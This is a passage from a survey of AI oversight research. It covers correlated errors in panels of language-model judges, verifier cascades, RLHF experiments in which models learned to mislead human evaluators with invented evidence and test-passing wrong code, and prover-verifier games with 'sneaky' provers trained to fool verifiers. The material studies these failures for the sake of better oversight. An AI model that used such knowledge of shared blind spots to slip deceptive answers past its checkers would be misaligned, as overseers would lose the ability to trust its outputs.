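Repetition works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, the same asymmetry that Christiano and Leike relied on. Like Christiano's repeated checks, repetition fails when the misses are not independent. If the model cannot detect a flaw, every attempt will miss it, the proof will get a 1, and the verifier will train on the wrong label.

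The best evidence that this did not happen often is how experts graded the final system's proofs for three contests. For each problem, the system revised its proofs until one passed 64 checks in a row, or for at most 16 rounds. It fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from a Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the system usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. However, this is a sample of only 24 problems. Other results in the paper, including a comparison with GPT-5, were judged by DeepSeek's own verifier, which may favour a generator trained on its verdicts.

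DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a learned verifier can keep up with a generator, but its verifier was not the weaker model. In each round of training, the generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. In the contests, a single model did both. This makes the verifier and generator equally able, but it also makes their errors somewhat less independent.

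The experts' labels also seem to have mattered. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers, without any new information, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. DeepSeek, by contrast, began with human judgements of both proofs and reports, and spent more computation on checking as the proofs got harder.

Later work has extended joint training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for checking its own answers became about as good at solving problems as one trained in the usual way, and its reasoning was better. So training a verifier can also strengthen the generator it has to keep up with. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for learning a verifier that checks reasoning one step at a time. These guarantees hold whether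 the reasoning comes from a fixed generator, one that is still training, or an adversary.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares training a generator and verifier together with training the generator while the verifier stays fixed. As the generator improved, the fixed verifier's error rate rose, while the jointly trained verifier's fell. These error rates combine wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, so they don't show how much of the rise came from mistakes becoming more convincing. The generator trained with the fixed verifier also ended up worse on all five benchmarks.

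## Panels of language-model judges that share their errors

If one verifier is too weak, developers can ask several and take a majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each juror is right more often than wrong, and the jurors make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows and is almost never wrong once the jury is large enough. Three independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time reach the right verdict 90 percent of the time, and nine reach it 98 percent of the time.

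The calculation depends on independence of errors, though. Nine judges who all miss the same mistakes are no better than one.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Cost kept the method rare outside safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap.

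Separately written programs can fail together, as two Lean kernels did on the Collatz "disproof". *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured how often this happens. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, required every program to pass 200 tests, and then ran all 27 on a million more.

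Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 percent of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected from their separate failure rates.

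The students had made mistakes at the same difficult points without copying from each other. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding.

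Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion, based on one small application, was only that voting may help less than the independence calculation predicts.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this weakens a panel. The nine judges came from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most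 common label as the right answer. Each judge mislabelled between 28 and 36 percent of the pairs.

Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, and the average was 0.391. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both judges are wrong on exactly the same items.

A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes. Averaging k independent votes divides the random error, measured as variance, by k. If the votes have an average correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent votes. The panel is therefore worth

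effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli's panel of nine judges is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation hardly helps. Five judges are equivalent to 1.96 votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated what the panel would have achieved if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently. The simulation allowed for the fact that some items are harder than others, using how much people disagreed about an item as the measure of difficulty. Kohli repeated the comparison on three other tests, the last of which asks which of two answers is better:

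| Test | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (similar sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because nobody can tell which judge is best without an answer key. On the main test, someone who picked a judge at random would have been right 67.5 percent of the time on average, 4.5 points less than the panel. But that gain is small compared with the roughly 26 points that independent judges would have added.

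Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong about 29 of those, or 9 percent. Kohli calculates that this error rate would have been about 0.02 percent if the judges' errors had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies, had a correlation of 0.603, the highest of any pair. A panel made up of the best judge from each of seven developers was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

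Some of these shared errors may not be errors. If 45 people say that a sentence implies another and 55 say it leaves the matter open, nine judges who side with the 45 have made a defensible choice. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the pairs that people disagreed about most. But ambiguity cannot be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

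### Do people share fewer errors?

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three tests with human labels, about twice as many as the models. The difference in panel size hardly matters, since a tenth judge would have raised the models' figure only from 2.18 to 2.21. The answer key matters more, because the right answer was defined as whatever most people said. A mistake that most people made therefore never counted as an error, while a mistake that most models made could. Kohli also drew the ten labels for each item at random from the pool, so the estimate doesn't account for habits that particular annotators share. People are probably more independent than the models, but by less than these figures suggest.

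In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.771 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are worth 1.18 independent votes. Part of any correlation between forecasts comes from the events, because a surprising result makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

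Language models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, because voting discards the right answer when most of the models choose the same wrong one.

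### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Panels would be a better long-term solution if models made more varied mistakes as they improved. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two benchmarks of multiple-choice questions. They needed a measure of similarity that does not rise just because both models are usually right. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent by chance. A simple measure counts only the matches beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

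similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models' results match on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The measure that Goel and colleagues used also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. In that study, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection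 between the models.

Faulty answer keys could again explain some of this trend. Models that know the subject will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a growing share of a model's errors as its real mistakes become rarer. The trend also comes from multiple-choice tests of models from 2025 or earlier, and may be different for long pieces of work.

Judges good enough to be worth adding to a panel tend to miss the same mistakes, which limits how much adding judges can help when one judge misses too much. This adds to the difficulty a weak verifier already faces, because strong generators' mistakes are harder to detect.

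### Judges that favour models like themselves

A judge's similarity to the generator also affects its scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a definite answer, the Llama model got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent.

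Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. The control was needed because more accurate models should get higher scores from any competent judge and may also resemble that judge more closely. Goel and colleagues point out that proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do.

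In another experiment, small models labelled the data for training larger ones. The larger model improved more when its mistakes had differed from its supervisor's. A weaker supervisor can therefore contribute something that a stronger model lacks, but only where the supervisor is right and the stronger model is wrong.

The judge most similar to a generator is the generator itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six image-reading models on questions about medical scans. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh conversation, they accepted an average of 71.0 percent of the wrong ones.

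That alone could mean that the models accept almost anything. So Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote them, and adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were. Every model was more likely to accept its own mistakes, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for other models' mistakes. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

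Jin and colleagues had a model solve the problem again without seeing the earlier answer, and in 79.0 percent of cases it made the same mistake or a compatible one. They got better results by turning the disagreement between the two attempts into a narrow question, such as which side of the scan a shadow is on. The model answered that question without seeing either attempt, and a fixed rule turned its observation into a verdict. In a trial, this overturned 23.9 percent of the wrong acceptances but also 12.1 percent of the right ones.

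These were small open models, and they accepted fewer wrong answers about everyday images than about medical ones. Still, a model that revises its work until it judges the work correct risks approving its own mistakes. When Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five rounds, it corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

### Ten checks in a row

Developers can also combine checks by accepting an answer only if it passes all of them. If the checks make independent errors and each accepts 30 percent of wrong answers, two checks together accept 9 percent and ten accept 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Christiano's argument about repeated checks relied on the same multiplication.

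Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models checks that share blind spots. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, close to 0 for an obvious mistake and close to 1 for a very convincing one. The answer passes k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of wrong answers that pass all k is the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers.

With independent errors, α would be 0.3 for every wrong answer. In Han's main example it is still 0.3 on average, but it varies so much that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The second check then does much worse than the first. A wrong answer that has already passed one check passes the next with probability

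0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51

where the first 0.3 is the average false-accept rate and the second is the correlation. The rate keeps rising because each check removes mostly the obvious mistakes. The ones that remain are those that are good at fooling this verifier. Han describes the variation in α with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In this example, a wrong answer that has passed j checks passes the next one with probability

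(0.7 + j) / (2.33 + j)

The table follows 1,000 right answers, all of which pass every check, and 1,000 wrong ones:

| Number of checks | False-accept rate of the last check | Wrong answers left | Wrong answers left if errors were independent | Accepted answers that are wrong | The same, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 300 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 51% | 153 | 90 | 13% | 8% |
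| 3 | 62% | 95 | 27 | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 2.4 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 86% | 18 | 0.006 | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

Ten correlated checks are still useful because they reduce the share of wrong answers from 50 percent to 1.8 percent. But someone who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about 3,000. This mistake is easy to make because the calculations with and without independence agree exactly after one check, which is when most people would measure the false-accept rate. Ten more correlated checks would leave roughly a third of the remaining wrong answers, whereas ten more independent checks would leave about one in 170,000.

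Even this assumes that every mistake has some chance of being caught. Suppose the verifier accepts the same tenth of the wrong answers every time it checks. Out of 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, at least 100 wrong ones will get through, so at least 9.1 percent of the accepted answers (100 of 1,100) will be wrong, however many more checks of the same kind are run. Such blind spots seem to be common. Han cites Ken Tsui's finding that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when these came from outside.

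More checks can even make accepted answers less likely to be right. Real verifiers also reject some right answers, and they are more likely to reject some than others. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average, but right answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong answers that almost always pass. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69 percent after one check to 79 percent after five, then falls to 62 percent after twenty. By then the checks have rejected most of the right answers but still accept the most convincing wrong ones.

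Han has tested this theory only on simulated data. It also treats the checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated runs of one model better than a panel of different ones. To apply it, developers would have to measure the correlation on the generator's own mistakes. Two verdicts on each of many wrong answers are enough for a rough estimate, but finding the ceiling is much harder. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could hardly distinguish mistakes that always pass from mistakes that pass 97 percent of the time, and separating them clearly took 50.

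A single checker's errors can also be correlated across answers to the same question, which makes them less likely to cancel out when a model trains on groups of such answers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers from real training data, using rule-based checkers for mathematics. The error correlation was 0.530, so eight verdicts were worth about 1.7 independent ones. The eight answers often have the same form, such as a fraction or a square root, and a checker that misreads one will probably misread the rest. Some of the correlation may only reflect differences in difficulty between questions, which Xin did not try to separate out.

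### How Weaver got more out of weak verifiers

After all this, it is surprising how well one panel of weak verifiers has done. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their system, Weaver, used 33 open models as verifiers to choose one of the 100. The averages over the four benchmarks were:

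| How the answer was chosen | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The first one | 68.4% |
| The most common one | 72.2% |
| Ten leading reward models with equal weight | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver gives more weight to better verifiers. If a verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, and its rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Suppose one good verifier, which accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, accepts an answer. Three poor verifiers, which accept 55 percent of right answers and 45 percent of wrong ones, reject it. The acceptance multiplies the odds by 9, and each rejection multiplies them by about 0.82. Together, the four verdicts make the odds almost five times as high, even though most of the verifiers rejected the answer.

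Weaver estimates these rates from how often the verifiers agree, since it doesn't know which answers are right. Verifiers that judge well agree with one another more often than ones that guess, because their verdicts all depend on whether the answer is right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used a few questions with known answers, about 1 percent of the data, to estimate how common right answers are and to set the score needed for acceptance. Without that information, a version of Weaver with a standard cut-off averaged 79.0 percent.

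This method assumes that the verifiers make mistakes independently. Verifiers that share errors violate that assumption, and they look reliable because they often agree. When Kohli tried an older method of the same kind on the nine judges, accuracy on the main test fell from 72.0 to 70.7 percent. Its best result on any of the four tests closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Kohli also weighted the judges by their measured accuracy, which raised accuracy on the main test by only 0.2 points.

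The two studies' results can be reconciled. Both found that simple voting adds little. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' study, ten of the leading verifiers, weighted equally, barely improved on taking Llama's first answer. Weighting helped in that study because the verifiers differed so much in quality, with success rates up to 37.5 percentage points apart. The error rates of Kohli's judges were all within about seven points of each other, which left little for weights to correct.

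The tasks also differed. Weaver only has to rank a correct answer first among 100. If all the verifiers score every answer to a question too high by the same amount, the order stays the same and the shared error does no harm. Kohli's judges had to give one verdict on each item, so a misreading shared by most of them decided the result.

Much of Weaver's gain may also come from finding one good verifier rather than from combining many. Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers one at a time, starting with the most accurate. The panel beat the best single verifier by at most 8.5 points, less than half of Weaver's 19-point gain over the first answer. New verifiers helped less as the panel grew, which the researchers attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

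Agreement among verifiers was still a useful guide to which answers need a closer look. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report in *Weaver*, a summary for general readers, that single verifiers were right between 43 and 62 percent of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy was 91 percent when at least 20 verifiers agreed and 48 percent when the panel was evenly split. But the 9 percent error rate when at least 20 agreed is the same as Kohli found among unanimous verdicts, and it is far too high for work where a single mistake matters.

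None of these experiments tests a weak panel against a much stronger generator. The largest verifiers had 72 billion parameters, slightly more than the model whose answers they judged. A second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers with up to 8 billion parameters. The share of right answers rose from 57.2 percent with a majority vote to 70.0 percent. A much stronger generator would make fewer obvious mistakes, and the verifiers would probably share more of the errors that remained.

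### Different judges or more judges

A panel can have few effective votes and still be accurate. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, used seven models with three prompts each to check labels on product descriptions, such as whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority verdict still matched the final labels 95.0 percent of the time, and no single judge did better. The number of effective votes indicates how much a panel can improve on its individual judges, and on an easy task those judges are already accurate.

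The 95.0 percent figure is somewhat too high, because experts reviewed only the cases where the panel disagreed with the original label, and all other labels were counted as correct. When an expert checked 400 of those other labels, 12 were wrong, and the judges had been divided on all 12. None of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample was wrong, whereas unanimous verdicts were wrong much more often in Kohli's tests. But with only 100 verdicts, the true error rate for unanimous verdicts could still be as high as 3 percent.

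Scarinci and colleagues also compared two ways of forming a panel of three judges. Three models from different developers, all given the same prompt, were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model given three different prompts. Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt, even though Kohli found that models from different developers are far from independent.

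By the formula for effective votes, a developer could gain more by finding judges that make different mistakes than by adding more judges of the same kind. If the average correlation in Kohli's panel fell from 0.39 to 0.20, nine judges would be worth 3.5 effective votes, more than an unlimited number of judges at the present correlation. Nobody has yet shown how to build language models that differ that much and are still good judges. Han suggests using other kinds of evidence, such as running a program or consulting an outside source, because a test that executes the code does not depend on how a language model reads it.

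## Training strong models to write checkable solutions

Besides using a panel to judge whatever the generator writes, developers can train the generator to write answers that are easier to check. The obvious method is to show people its answers and reward it for the ones they approve. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) works roughly like this, except that a reward model usually replaces the people during training. But the generator may learn to make its answers look right whether or not they are.

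### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this danger with human evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs.

Wen and colleagues designed the rewards to imitate human approval. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they based the reward on the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

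People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators of the story answers had three minutes for each one. The 10 students who checked programs had ten minutes and could run them. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although hardly any more of them were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false-accept rates were:

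| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model might begin an argument by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas earlier ones had usually failed the first. The new programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs, so they had not become careless.

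In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined this experiment's code and found serious flaws. The reward models never saw the stories. The model in training saw only about the first tenth of a typical story, which was too little to answer the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. So the model usually had no way to find the right answer, and because the reward could not depend on whether it did, the model could only learn to sound convincing.

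Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, full stories, a newer model and a prompt that let it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

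This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, at least for the stories. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the 28 percent of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen's group said they left the information out deliberately, because real reviewers cannot read everything either. This fairly describes a weak verifier's position. But a strong generator would often know the right answer, and the model in this experiment usually could not. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns when neither it nor its supervisor can tell what is true, which is a different problem from supervising a more knowledgeable model.

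### Training on correct answers alone

If a model is rewarded for matching an answer key, being persuasive does not increase its reward. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained this way misled people far less often when it was wrong. But this reward does not encourage clear writing either.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The model's solutions grew longer, included several ways of working through each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging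 solutions from less heavily trained models.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle. They gave a second model the reasoning without the question and checked whether it reached the same answer as it did with both. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the reasoning scored worse on this measure for 17 of the 40. On a task that involved rearranging tables of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

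When Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that passed their test, the reasoning improved without losing accuracy. But the test measures only whether the reasoning points clearly to an answer. A clear argument for a wrong answer also passes, so this reward does not help a verifier distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

More capable models are not reliably clearer to weaker ones either. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave small models the beginnings of correct solutions by 12 open models and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. Solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh on this measure. However, those by Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a model can evidently be both capable and easy to follow. The overall correlation between accuracy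 and usefulness to weaker models was only −0.39.

### The prover-verifier game

To make solutions checkable, training has to reward clarity without rewarding deception. Anil and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed doing this with a game in which a generator, called the *prover*, tries to convince a verifier. Kirchner and colleagues adapted it to mathematics written in ordinary language. They call a prover's solutions checkable by a verifier if two conditions hold:

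- *Completeness*: the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts its solutions.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution by any prover of the same model family.

Completeness here requires the prover to be correct and the verifier to accept its solution. The soundness is weaker than a Lean kernel's, which does not depend on who wrote the proof. Kirchner and colleagues look for provers and verifiers that come close to meeting both conditions, since neural networks will not meet them perfectly.

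The training needs problems with known answers and proceeds in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions, some of them wrong.
2. A much smaller verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The prover trains on a separate set of problems. A prompt tells it to be either *helpful* or *sneaky*. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that do.
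4. The new solutions, including the successful deceptions, join the verifier's training data. The next round starts again from the original models.

The reward compares a solution's score with the average for that prover's attempts at the same problem. If the score is above average by an amount d, the rewards are:

| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | +d | −d |
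| Wrong, score above average | −d | +d |
| Score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in round 3 is right, so a verifier has to compare the steps with the question to find the mistake.

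This pressure on the verifier can disappear if the two provers write in different styles. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized giving the answer each role required, correct for the helpful prover and wrong for the sneaky one, over the verifier's score. A tiny model could then easily tell the two provers' solutions apart by style. A verifier trained on these solutions can do well by recognizing which prover wrote each one, without learning to check it.

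They also proved a theorem about an ideal version of the game, in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the provers then respond as well as possible. The game reaches an *equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If any wrong solution could fool the verifier, the sneaky prover would find it, but in real training it searches for only a limited number of steps.

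### OpenAI's results on grade-school mathematics

In the main experiment, the prover's initial training used about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's. To find out whether solutions written for a small model were also clearer to people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. They collected 15,983 judgments on an even mix of correct and wrong solutions.

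People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, which resembled human-written ones. It is encouraging that writing for a small model also helped people judge the solutions, since nobody had rated them for clarity during training.

The prover also became more accurate, but it improved only about half as much as a model trained on correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026) report final accuracies of 60 and 80 percent, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy in exchange for checkability the *legibility tax*.

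Some of the tax may come from the training method. Under the reward in the table, the helpful prover loses a full point for a correct solution with a below-average score, but much less for a wrong solution that scores slightly above average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because it made training work better, but it prioritizes convincing the verifier over being right. The same model also played both prover roles, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because learning to deceive interfered with learning to help.

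The verifier's size also mattered. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced rambling nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings. If they are right, a weaker verifier has an advantage, as long as it is capable enough to follow the solutions.

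The evidence that the sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Mathematicians usually solve a problem in scratch work and then write a proof for other people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that AI could do the same, with one model solving the problem and another rewriting the solution to make it readable. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026.

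They first trained a *solver* only to get correct answers, then kept it fixed. A *translator* rewrote the solver's work. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and write a solution the verifier would accept. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to write a convincing solution for a different one. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution.

Kim and Lee proved that this game is in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

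- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts its translation whenever that answer is correct.
- The verifier rejects every possible solution with a wrong answer.

The solver no longer has to be right every time. When its answer is wrong, the faithful translator has to justify that answer, and the verifier rejects it.

As in the original game, the proof assumes that the verifier chooses first and that the translators can write anything and always find their best response. It also assumes that a perfect verifier is among the available choices. That is a large assumption for a weak verifier, because the question is whether one can tell all right solutions from wrong ones. The theorem describes what an equilibrium would look like but does not show that a weak verifier can reach one.

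In the experiment, the solver and translator started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored as follows on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the legibility tax on accuracy almost disappeared. But a translator that returned the solver's text unchanged would have done just as well in this table. The experiment succeeds only if the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test that on people. They report that the text became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the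 first.

Kim and Lee acknowledge that the comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because their single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator could read the solver's finished work. That alone might explain much of the difference between 22.3 and 56.9 percent.

A test with people would be especially useful because explanations written after the answer can make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more answers, including many wrong ones, when they saw a model's reasoning or an explanation in favour of its answer. They judged better when they saw arguments for and against the answer, but even then 40.9 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong. These explanations did not come from a prover-verifier game, which might produce better ones, but the results show that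 clear writing alone does not ensure that people catch wrong answers.

### Deceptions the verifier has not met

This game trains a verifier against one family of provers. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with new sneaky provers, some of which used different rewards. Larger verifiers resisted these attacks better. After the first round, none of the attacks fooled a verifier one hundredth the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, while a verifier one thousandth the prover's size remained vulnerable until round 4. The researchers describe these tests as "far from complete".

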